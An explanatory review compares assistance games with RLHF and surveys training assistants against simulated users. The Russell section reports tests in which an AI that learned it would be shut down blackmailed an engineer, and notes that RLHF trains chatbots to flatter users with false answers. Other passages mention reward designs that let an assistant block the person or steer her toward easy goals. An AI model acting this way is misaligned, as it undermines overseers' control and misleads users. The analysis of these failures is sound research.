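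One interpretation is that pretraining made the inference step look unnecessary, but no developer seems to have given this as a reason. Leike came close. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he recalls that a few years earlier the path to very capable AI seemed to be training agents from scratch in games. Such agents would have known little about human values. He told 80,000 Hours that language models had turned out to be "super helpful" for alignment because they understand natural language and know so much about humans. He was explaining his optimism, though, not why OpenAI had passed over assistance games.

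This justification has a gap, because pretraining teaches a model about people in general, and an assistance game requires it to learn what a particular person wants. In Maya's kitchen, the robot might learn from pretraining that about half of people want coffee in the morning and that someone who reaches for a grinder probably does. The first is the prior and the second is the human model, the two inputs that a designer finds hardest to supply. The robot would still have to watch Maya and update its belief. Pretraining may even help with the missing assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because people write constantly about each other's goals and mistakes. So what a language model has read ought to make assistance games easier to set up, but it doesn't replace them.

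Knowing what someone wants is also different from trying to provide it. A good con artist knows exactly what his victim wants.

### "Imitation humans"

Russell's main criticism of language models is that the same text might give them goals as well as knowledge. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science, UC Berkeley*, told a US Senate forum that developers train these models to imitate humans, and that the models "may absorb all-too-human goals in the process". He considers this worse than giving a machine a faulty fixed objective. The engineers who wrote that objective can at least read it, but he argues that nobody knows what a language model's objectives are or what might activate them.

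He explained his reasoning at a later conference, which Hindustan Times covered in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The people who produced the training data want to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse, win votes and gain power. A system that imitates them closely enough will probably acquire the same objectives, and he calls the result "imitation humans". In *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he emphasised to Sinha that the systems acquire these objectives for themselves and not to further anyone else's.

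The robot that copied Maya's reward function and then tried to get coffee for itself was easy to fix because a designer had written its objective. When a system acquires its objective through imitation, there is no written objective to correct. Russell's alternative is still the assistance game, which he presented alongside the same criticism in 2024, according to *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

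His evidence is about self-preservation. He cites tests in which a system learned that an engineer was going to switch it off, searched the engineer's email, found something compromising and blackmailed him. A wish to survive copied from humans would explain this, but so would Russell's older point that blocking interference helps a system achieve almost any objective. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this kind of self-preservation need not involve any human desire to go on living.

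If the motive to stay active is purely instrumental, it should disappear when staying active no longer helps with the task. If the system has copied the motive from people, it may persist, and the system should also show other human wishes that don't help with the task. The blackmail tests, as Russell describes them, don't settle which explanation is right.

Russell's description also fits only part of the training, since the reinforcement learning stage is not imitation. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with ERR Novaator, the science desk of Estonia's public broadcaster, he criticizes that stage on different grounds, saying that it trains chatbots to please, so they give users the answer they expect even when it is false. He again recommends a machine that is never completely certain of its objective.

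An assistance game might not fix the first of these faults. Laidlaw and colleagues propose it as a replacement for RLHF, so a company would still start with a pretrained network, which would already have whatever objectives it had picked up from human text. The game would penalise those objectives when they made the user worse off during training, but by Shah's argument, that doesn't determine what the program does outside training.

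### Ratings were cheap, and they worked

The most ordinary explanation is that RLHF was easier to run and gave good results early. Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF works well when people can look at what a system is doing and tell whether it is good. He said people could mostly do this at the time because the tasks they gave ChatGPT weren't very complex. He didn't compare RLHF with assistance games, so this explanation too is an interpretation of why companies chose it.

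RLHF costs less than an assistance game because it requires less from people. An RLHF contractor only judges finished answers, so she doesn't need a goal of her own, and once engineers have fitted a reward model to her judgments, they can train the language model without her.

An assistance game needs someone who has a goal, doesn't simply tell the machine what it is, and responds to whatever the machine does. If each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step had opened a conversation with five further messages from the user, a single pass through the prompts would have required 155,000 further messages. The engineers couldn't have kept reusing these messages, because the model asks different questions after an update and the stored messages answer the old ones. A program could play the user, but in 2022 the most plausible candidates were the same language models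 that OpenAI was trying to make usable.

An early chatbot would have gained little from the extra effort of using an assistance game. Shah and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to reward learning when all the communication happens before the assistant acts. A conversation in which the user types a question, reads one reply and leaves is close to that case.

This explanation fits the companies' behaviour better than the others, but it is also the most out of date. Laboratories can now clearly afford training that goes beyond single replies. However, an automatic checker can score their long agent runs without a person, whereas an assistance game still needs a person, or something standing in for one, with a goal hidden from the assistant.

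Leike also didn't expect RLHF to scale, because people would lose the ability to judge what more capable systems produce. He pointed out that it trains a system to avoid the mistakes that humans would find, whereas people want it to avoid the ones they would miss too. He wanted to use models to help people evaluate other models' work. For example, if one model points out a possible bug in another model's code, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it. Better human evaluation was one of the main directions of OpenAI's wider effort to align systems smarter than people, to which the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023.

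So at least one leading developer saw the weakness in RLHF and chose to improve the ratings. That makes sense if the main worry is that raters will miss errors. It helps less when a user's request is ambiguous, because a contractor who catches every error still doesn't know which kind of coffee Maya meant.

### A poor fit with current practice

All of these explanations concern how well assistance games suited the methods and costs of their time. Russell doesn't think that should decide the matter. In the ERR Novaator interview, speaking of neural networks in general, he complains that researchers found something that more or less works and are now charging ahead with that one idea. He recalls that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were in fashion in the mid-1980s, and says that if everyone had abandoned neural networks then, there would be no large language models today.

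A defender of assistance games made a similar reply in the 2023 exchange about whether they were irrelevant to deep learning. The critic relied partly on a remark that Russell's proposal would require a shift in the entire way people do AI. The defender answered that turning the field towards language modelling in 2016 to build helpful chatbots would have required such a shift too. Yet research on language models was never irrelevant to deep learning, and it grew out of the deep learning of that period.

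This shows that an idea can fit current practice poorly and still be relevant. It doesn't show that assistance games will follow the same path, since many ideas that didn't fit in 2016 still don't. Language models also had an advantage that assistance games lack, because people had already spent decades filling the internet with text to train them on. Conversations are easy to find there too, but they rarely come with a record of what each person privately wanted and how much of it they got.

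## Training assistants against people or simulated users with hidden goals

Researchers can get a record of what each person privately wanted by assigning the goals themselves. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, the person, or a program that plays the person, gets the plan of a house to build from cubic blocks, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan.

### Helping to build an unknown house

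The building site has 1,100 positions, and each holds one of ten types of block, counting air. On every turn, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every position and block type, there are over 20,000 actions, although usually only a few are possible at a given moment. The players cannot talk, so the assistant can infer the person's plan only from what they build. The houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

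Both players earn 1 point when an action brings the building a step closer to the plan and lose 1 when it takes it a step further away. The assistant needs little knowledge of the plan for some jobs, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but needs much more for decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues started with a fixed human model, a network that imitates human players. Fixing the human model turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They then looked for the assistant's best response to that model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, the assistant contributed nothing, and the human model took 203 building actions, compared with 200 when it played alone.

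If one in ten of the blocks the assistant places early in training is right, each block earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. PPO therefore trains the assistant to do nothing, so it never discovers that it could guess better by watching the person. The reward signal is also noisy because the human's actions affect the shared reward too.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to improve PPO's performance with three changes. They removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and added a training term that encouraged correct blocks. The best version built 7% of the house. They warn that the second change could be dangerous and means the assistant is no longer playing an assistance game. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks could earn more by preventing the person from placing any.

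### Four outputs and a tree search

AssistanceZero separates guessing the person's plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating many possible continuations before each move. Simulating a continuation requires the next state and the reward for each move, and the rules of chess specify both. But in an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see.

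AssistanceZero fills these gaps with a neural network that reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- a policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant might take
- a value, which estimates how much reward is still to come
- a belief over goals, which gives the probability of each block type at each position
- a prediction of the person's next action

The third output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable because the network produces ten numbers for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 in all, rather than a probability for every house. Since the reward counts blocks, these numbers are enough to estimate the value of placing a block. If the network is 80% sure that a position should hold a plank, placing one there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

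The search then builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

1. Choose an assistant action that the policy favours or that has done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward from the belief over goals.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, and let the value output stand in for the rest of the game.
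5. Use the total to update the estimate for every action along the way.

The assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. Training moves the policy towards the search's choices and the value estimate towards the rewards that followed. The training program has access to the true plan and the human model's actions, so it can also correct the assistant's belief about the plan and its predictions of those actions.

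Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses they had not used in training:

| Human model's partner | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | |
| Standard PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

After training, the assistant did just as well with the search switched off, using only the policy output. The search had helped train the network, which by the end had learned what the search could add.

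AssistanceZero bears on Shah's objection that nobody can make sure a trained network holds a belief over goals. Its network has an output for that belief, and the assistant's plans depend on it during the search. When the search is turned off, the network still outputs a belief, but nothing guarantees that the assistant's actions depend on it.

### Which human model trains the best assistant

An assistant that works well with a simulated user may still be useless to people. To choose a better model of human behavior, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions, they had help from an experienced player who couldn't see the plan.

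They then compared eight human models. Two maximised reward, one trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three models imitated the recorded people, one using the solo sessions, one the assisted sessions and one both. The last three combined imitation with planning, searching for high reward but starting from what the imitating network would do. The table shows the imitation and planning models that used all 18 sessions. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did.

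| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | | 25% | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build far faster than people and predict their actions poorly. The imitation models predict individual actions best, but their small mistakes accumulate, and after ten minutes they have finished only half as much as a person. Adding planning makes the predictions slightly less accurate and brings the pace close to that of real people.

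Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The two reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants, and imitation with planning produced the best.

That is a problem for the Boltzmann-rational model, which much of the theory relies on. Skalse and Abate showed that the model can tolerate large errors about how noisy a person's choices are, but they assumed unlimited data. Accurate probabilities matter much more for an assistant that has to infer what roof a person wants from the first few blocks.

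### What sixteen people thought of it

For the test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained with one of the planning models. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a baseline assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the baseline 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

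Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Breaking a block is evidence about the person's plan, and the assistant updates its belief about the neighbouring positions too.

The baseline was meant to resemble the way companies train language models. As a counterpart to pretraining, its developers first trained a network that did not see the plan to predict the human model's actions in 10,000 simulated games. They then fine-tuned the network to imitate the expert helper. In simulation, the baseline built 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero.

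The imitation baseline learned from only nine recorded sessions of the expert helping, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated partner for as long as its developers liked. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for the baseline, but its low rating may still partly reflect a shortage of examples.

The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF. In RLHF for language models, raters compare single replies, and the researchers explain that the equivalent here would be to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater can hardly judge whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. This is a fair reason not to copy the language-model procedure exactly, though raters could have compared longer clips. The experiment shows that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help people, but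 not that the result is better than RLHF.

### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a proposal for chat assistants, in which messages replace building actions and the hidden goal comes from a large collection of written task descriptions. A language model, prompted with one of these descriptions and perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, plays the user. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

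They present this as future work, but three other groups published something close to it in the same year. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to help simulated users write documents, program and solve maths problems. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built eight small games in which an assistant interacts with a simulated user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite precise software engineering and web research requests as vague ones. The assistant sees only the vague version, while the simulated user can consult the precise one.

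| | What the assistant can't see | Who plays the user in training | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues (proposal) | A task description or a set of tests | A prompted language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats | Completing the task by the end of the conversation |
| Wu and colleagues | A target document or problem | GPT-4o-mini | A result that matches the reference, an engaging conversation, and brevity |
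| Qian and colleagues | Depends on the game, for example travel preferences or a secret object | Qwen3-32B | Progress on each turn, scored mostly by fixed rules |
| Sun and colleagues | The precise version of the request | GPT-5-Nano | Completing the task, asking only easy questions, and respecting the user's preferred style |

All three differ from InstructGPT's training by rewarding what a reply leads to. Wu and colleagues score a reply by letting the simulated user and the assistant continue for a few turns, then rating the whole conversation. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user wanted. CollabLLM asks about such choices first. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness gave the finished but wrong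 program a higher score than the question. When the score took two or three further turns into account, the question scored clearly higher. This is a single case, but it shows the reason for the complaint that rating single replies discourages questions.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to be proactive. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. For documents, a score for overlap with the target text rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains, and the absolute gains are small. The other headline result, a 46% increase in "interactivity", is based on a language model's ratings of how engaging the conversations were. The training reward included a similar rating, so this gain is less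 surprising.

CollabLLM's tendency to ask clarifying questions carried over to a question-answering test it had not been trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

Qian and colleagues' eight games include booking a trip for a user with unstated preferences and guessing what object the user is thinking of. A good question narrows down the object but earns no points itself, a problem that had also made PPO fail in Minecraft. Training collapsed when they rewarded each turn only for its own points. It worked best when every turn in a conversation got the same credit, based on a total that counts early progress more heavily.

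The best trained model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.57 across the games, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.47 and GPT-4o at 0.44. An untrained model four times its size scored 0.31. The comparison models are now old. The trained model did much better than GPT-4o at booking trips (0.57 against 0.36) but much worse at guessing objects (0.56 against 0.85), a game it was not trained on.

Sun and colleagues focused mainly on the user's effort. A question is easy if the user's precise request contains the answer. Their reward function subtracts 0.1 if the user has to think and then say that she doesn't know, and 0.5 if she has to look something up, for example by reading the code herself. Each simulated user also has a preference about how the assistant should behave, such as asking questions only at the beginning. Training raised a 36-billion-parameter model's average score for task success,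 low-effort questions and respect for preferences from 45 to 62 out of 100, compared with 40 for GPT-5.

They also trained a version that earned reward for task success alone. On the programming task, it found the code to change about as well as the full method did, scoring 56.8 compared with 56.3. But it kept the user's effort low in only 42% of sessions, compared with 76% for the full method. So a shared goal isn't enough to make an assistant considerate if the reward leaves out the user's time. The formal definition allows for this cost, because the reward can depend on the human's actions, but the designer has to include it.

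### Assistance games in all but name?

None of the three papers discusses assistance games in its review of related work. Wu and colleagues connect their reward to causal inference, and Qian and colleagues relate theirs to earlier reinforcement learning environments. However, *ACCORD* (2026), a test of how well agents serve users with several preferences, models collaboration with these users as a POMDP with a hidden goal and cites all three papers as ways to train agents for it.

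The three systems have no separate output for a belief over goals, but the definition of an assistance game doesn't require one, and training can produce the right behaviour without it. Suppose many training conversations open with "order more coffee", and the simulated user wants beans in half of them and ground coffee in the other half. The right order scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. A model that always guesses averages 0.5, while one that asks first gets 0.9. Because the same opening message appears with both goals, training favours the reply with the best average score across them, which is the same reply a machine with a 50:50 belief would choose.

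The reward functions fit the definition less well. CollabLLM rewards the assistant partly for being engaging, whatever the user's goal is, so the assistant can earn that part of the reward without helping her reach her goal. One UserRL game rewards the assistant for changing the simulated user's opinion, which may be a useful skill but isn't something the user asked for. Sun and colleagues' training is closest to an assistance game because it rewards only things a user could plausibly want.

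In all three, the simulated user follows a fixed prompt rather than acting as a second player trying to maximise a shared reward. This doesn't disqualify them, because AssistanceZero also trains with a fixed human model, and all four train the assistant to find a best response to that fixed behaviour.

Researchers have therefore begun training assistants this way, though apparently without much influence from the earlier theory, and in research models with 4 to 36 billion parameters. The three papers give no evidence about how the largest developers train their products. In *ACCORD*, the best of five widely used models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a simulated user's preferences less than 30% of the time. That model dates from 2025, and the test is harder than the tasks above because some preferences arise or change during the conversation.

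### How much simulated users resemble people

How well a best response works with real people depends on how accurately the human model captures their behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues checked their human models against recordings of real players before choosing one. The language-model projects mostly prompt a model to act like a user and rely on it to be realistic.

Two groups have tested that assumption on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. They rated similarity from 0 to 100, combining four measures of behaviour with the agent's success rate and the user's rating of the agent afterwards. Separate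 groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

The simulators were too cooperative and too much alike. They tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. According to Zhou and colleagues, this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. The simulators also rated the agent too highly, with GPT-5.1 overrating its overall performance by 18% of the scale.

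GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user in CollabLLM's training, scored 72.1 on this index, and GPT-4o, which plays the user in UserRL's tests, scored 71.2. Each project uses its own prompts and tasks, so these scores may not apply exactly to its simulated users.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks. The tasks came evenly from six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed. Some of the second difference probably comes from how the tasks were selected, since the agent may have failed a task five times in a row by chance.

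Averaging over all six levels hides most of this, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Overall, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated user and 45% with the Americans. The gap also depends on who the people are. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a benchmark with one standard simulated customer would miss a large difference in service. Switching simulators while keeping the same agent raised its success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67% to 76%, a change that a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

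Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to find out who had caused each failure. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 49% of cases and the user alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24% and the user in 62%. An assistant that trains with simulators therefore gets relatively little practice with users who misread, forget or answer only half a question, though these are the users a cooperative assistant should help most.

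The effect on the claimed gains depends on how the researchers measured them. In the coffee example, asking beats guessing by 0.4 if the user always gives a clear answer. If only half of real users do, and the assistant has to guess for the rest, asking earns 0.65 and the advantage falls to 0.15. Training with the cooperative simulator still teaches the right habit, but more than half of the measured benefit would not appear in practice.

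There is direct evidence that models learn the habits of the simulator they train with. When Qian and colleagues trained with GPT-4o as the user instead of the cheaper Qwen3-32B, their models generally scored higher in tests where GPT-4o also played the user. They think the models had probably adapted to GPT-4o's way of interacting. The models trained with Qwen3-32B still did well in those tests, so a good deal of the skill transfers, at least from one language model to another.

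Results with real people are more convincing, and all four projects include some. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers write a document with one of three assistants. They report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time by 10.4%. Every conversation had to last at least eight turns, which may have favoured an assistant built for long conversations. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Sun and colleagues report significantly higher satisfaction among real users in coding tasks.

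In two of Qian and colleagues' games, the trained models did better with people than with GPT-4o as the user. The 8-billion-parameter model guessed the secret object 78% of the time with people and 56% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the task as a shared game and volunteered hints. In customer service, by contrast, simulated users were easier to work with than people. Qian and colleagues don't report testing an untrained model with the same people, so the result can't show how much the training helped.

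Laidlaw and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the simulated user on real chats, but the early evidence is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like humans. The best scored 67.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 69.5. More capable general models weren't reliably more realistic either, except within the GPT series. Prompting helps somewhat. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups they had represented worst.

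The human participants are an imperfect standard too. In both τ-bench studies they played customers from written instructions, and some of their mistakes may come from this role-playing, since real customers are less likely to forget details such as which item they want to return.

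## Inferring what a user wants from a request

Researchers who train with simulated users write down the hidden goal in advance, but real users type a short request and leave the assistant to infer the rest. Suppose Maya gives her assistant a folder of 200 files and types "clean up this folder". She doesn't say whether she wants the old files deleted or only organized, and some of them may be her only copies.

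### Three ways to read one request

The assistant could follow the literal words. An empty folder is perfectly clean, so deleting everything would satisfy the request.

The assistant could also guess the most likely intention and act on it. Suppose 80% of people who type this request want the old files deleted, and the other 20% want everything kept and sorted. An assistant that guesses will delete the old files and be right four times out of five.

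Or it could hold a belief over both intentions and pick the action that does best on average:

| Action | If she wants old files gone (80%) | If she wants everything kept (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old files | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Sort everything by topic | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Move the old files to a subfolder called "old" | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Moving the files is the second-best response to either intention, but it has the best average outcome because a wrong deletion does so much harm. With these numbers, deleting becomes the best choice only when the assistant is more than 96% sure that she wants the files gone.

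As with the two assistants that asked about coffee beans, a cautious habit can look just like a belief until the circumstances change. If Maya has a full backup, a wrong deletion might cost 2 instead of 100, and deleting then averages 7.6. An assistant that acts on a belief would now delete the files, while one that has merely learned never to delete anything would still move them. (It could also ask her, if the answer is worth the interruption.)

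### Working backwards from a plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that computes this kind of belief explicitly. In the main test, a person and a robot move around a grid of rooms. The person wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of the same colour. After a few moves, the person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

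CLIPS handles this roughly as follows:

1. For each gem, plan how the person and the robot could fetch it together.
2. Assume that the person carries out her half of the plan with some Boltzmann-rational noise, expects the robot to do the other half, and sometimes mentions a few important steps that lie ahead.
3. Use a language model to estimate how likely her exact words would be if she had those steps in mind.
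4. Update the belief: new b(gem) ∝ old b(gem) × P(her actions | plan for that gem) × P(her words | plan for that gem).
5. Choose the robot action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the belief.

The language model here only scores how well a sentence fits a plan. It doesn't have to infer what the person wants, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters was enough for some of the tests.

The robot must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far and the joint plan for one gem doesn't require its help, it would conclude that the person wants that gem. CLIPS therefore updates only on what the person does and says.

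Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 gem problems and showed them to 100 people, who judged which gem the person wanted and how the robot should help. They compared these judgments with those of CLIPS, versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the actions, a program that took the instruction literally, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. Precision is the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that was chosen.

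| | Probability given to the true gem | Precision of help | Recall of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal instruction | | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Random guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little, but they made the words much more informative. The pattern was similar in 25 simulated household problems, where CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone. In one of those problems, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that she means three of each. GPT-4V's low scores are weak evidence about current models, since it is an old model and had to read the grid from a picture.

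One gem problem closely resembles the case of Maya's folder. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both of the gems she might want, so CLIPS unlocks that door without determining which gem she wants.

These results come from a setting that suited CLIPS, because the simulated person the robot helped followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes people make. CLIPS also has to list every possible goal, which is easy with four gems but impossible with everything that "clean up" might mean. And it can't ask questions. Its planning method picks each action as if all doubt about the goal would disappear right afterwards, so it assigns no value to finding out more.

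### When nobody can list the goals

Hadfield-Menell, who led the original work on assistance games, has worked with Ma, Qu and others to remove the fixed list. Their *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) replaces the single hidden goal θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks about allergies. In the revised version of the paper, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

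Under this definition, if the assistant's actions can affect which goals the user adopts, it can get more reward by talking her into goals that are easy to satisfy. A fixed θ rules this out, because nothing the assistant does can change it.

Exact inference over an open set of goals is intractable, so Ma and colleagues use language models for each step of a method they call GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue). Their first version prompted a model to simulate users with different intentions and used its responses to weigh candidate goals. The revision describes the weighing as a tournament. A language model reads the latest exchange and proposes several lists of goals, such as "vanilla sponge, no dairy, serves 12". It then compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better represents what the user wants. A clear win adds two points to a list's wins, and a clear loss adds two points to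 its losses. If the model finds both lists equally likely, each gets one win, and if it finds both equally unlikely, each gets one loss. The score is

(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).

The assistant acts on lists that score at least 0.85 with low variance, and it can ask about the others. A list with three clear wins and no losses scores 0.875 and passes. With one clear loss, a list needs eight clear wins to pass.

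These scores are easy for a person to read and correct, but they are not probabilities that a list is right. Several lists can score 0.9, and a bad list can score well if the others are worse. Ma and colleagues showed how much this matters in an experiment with 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the answers as candidate goals. When the correct answer was among the candidates, the tournament ranked it first every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate or for a distribution succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament fell to 33%, about the same as every other method, which suggests that the main difficulty was coming up with the right goal.

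Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD as a complete assistant for grocery shopping, household robotics and programming, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users. One baseline gave the assistant the whole conversation and another gave it a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This comparison favours GOOD, because they tried seven configurations of it and only one of each baseline. GOOD also scored much higher on "interpretability", but they acknowledge that the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

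### Settling on rules

If Maya asks for the same kind of help every week, the assistant shouldn't have to work out her preferences again each time. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a system called CLIPR (unrelated to CLIPS). It first looks through example requests for choices that the conversation hasn't settled, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks the user about those. It then compiles the answers into a short numbered list of rules, such as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch".

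The user then accepts or corrects each decision. When accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, CLIPR may ask another question and revise its list of rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last change.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested it on requests with several reasonable responses, only one of which fitted the user's preferences. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched those preferences, averaged over four language models. GATE is an earlier method that asks similar questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules.

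| Task | No information about the user | GATE | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50 | 64 | 83 |
| Tidying a house | 28 | 34 | 48 |
| Fetching objects | 31 | 60 | 67 |

The rules probably explain part of the gap, but CLIPR also learned from feedback on its decisions. These tests used synthetic preferences. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR matched their preferences 84% of the time on familiar kinds of request, compared with 70% for GATE. On unfamiliar kinds, the figures were 87% and 85%, not a significant advantage.

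CLIPR infers intentions in the second of the three ways. Its guess is much better informed, but its list of rules doesn't record how certain each one is. If Maya has said that she likes old files deleted, the resulting rule gives the assistant no reason to hesitate before deleting the folder that holds her only wedding photos. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave explicit handling of uncertainty to future work, and they assume that preferences stay the same.

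### Preferences that don't exist yet

The *ACCORD* test separates four kinds of preference. Some are unstated. Some are flexible, so a near miss still earns partial credit. Some are impossible to satisfy, and the agent has to discover this and negotiate a substitute. The last kind forms only when the agent brings something up. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes may decide she wants them after the agent mentions a pair that has them.

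Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, scored as follows, where 1 means full satisfaction:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible at first | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed during the task | 0.23 | 0.65 |

If a user hasn't formed a preference, the agent has to show her the options, because asking "what features do you want?" cannot uncover one. A belief over goals doesn't help much either if it covers only the goals she might have had at the start.

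But under this scoring, an agent that never mentions carbon-fibre plates loses points for leaving a preference unsatisfied, even though its user never formed that preference. One could equally say that she got exactly the shoes she wanted. Which description is right depends on whether helping her means satisfying the preferences she has or those she would have if she knew more.

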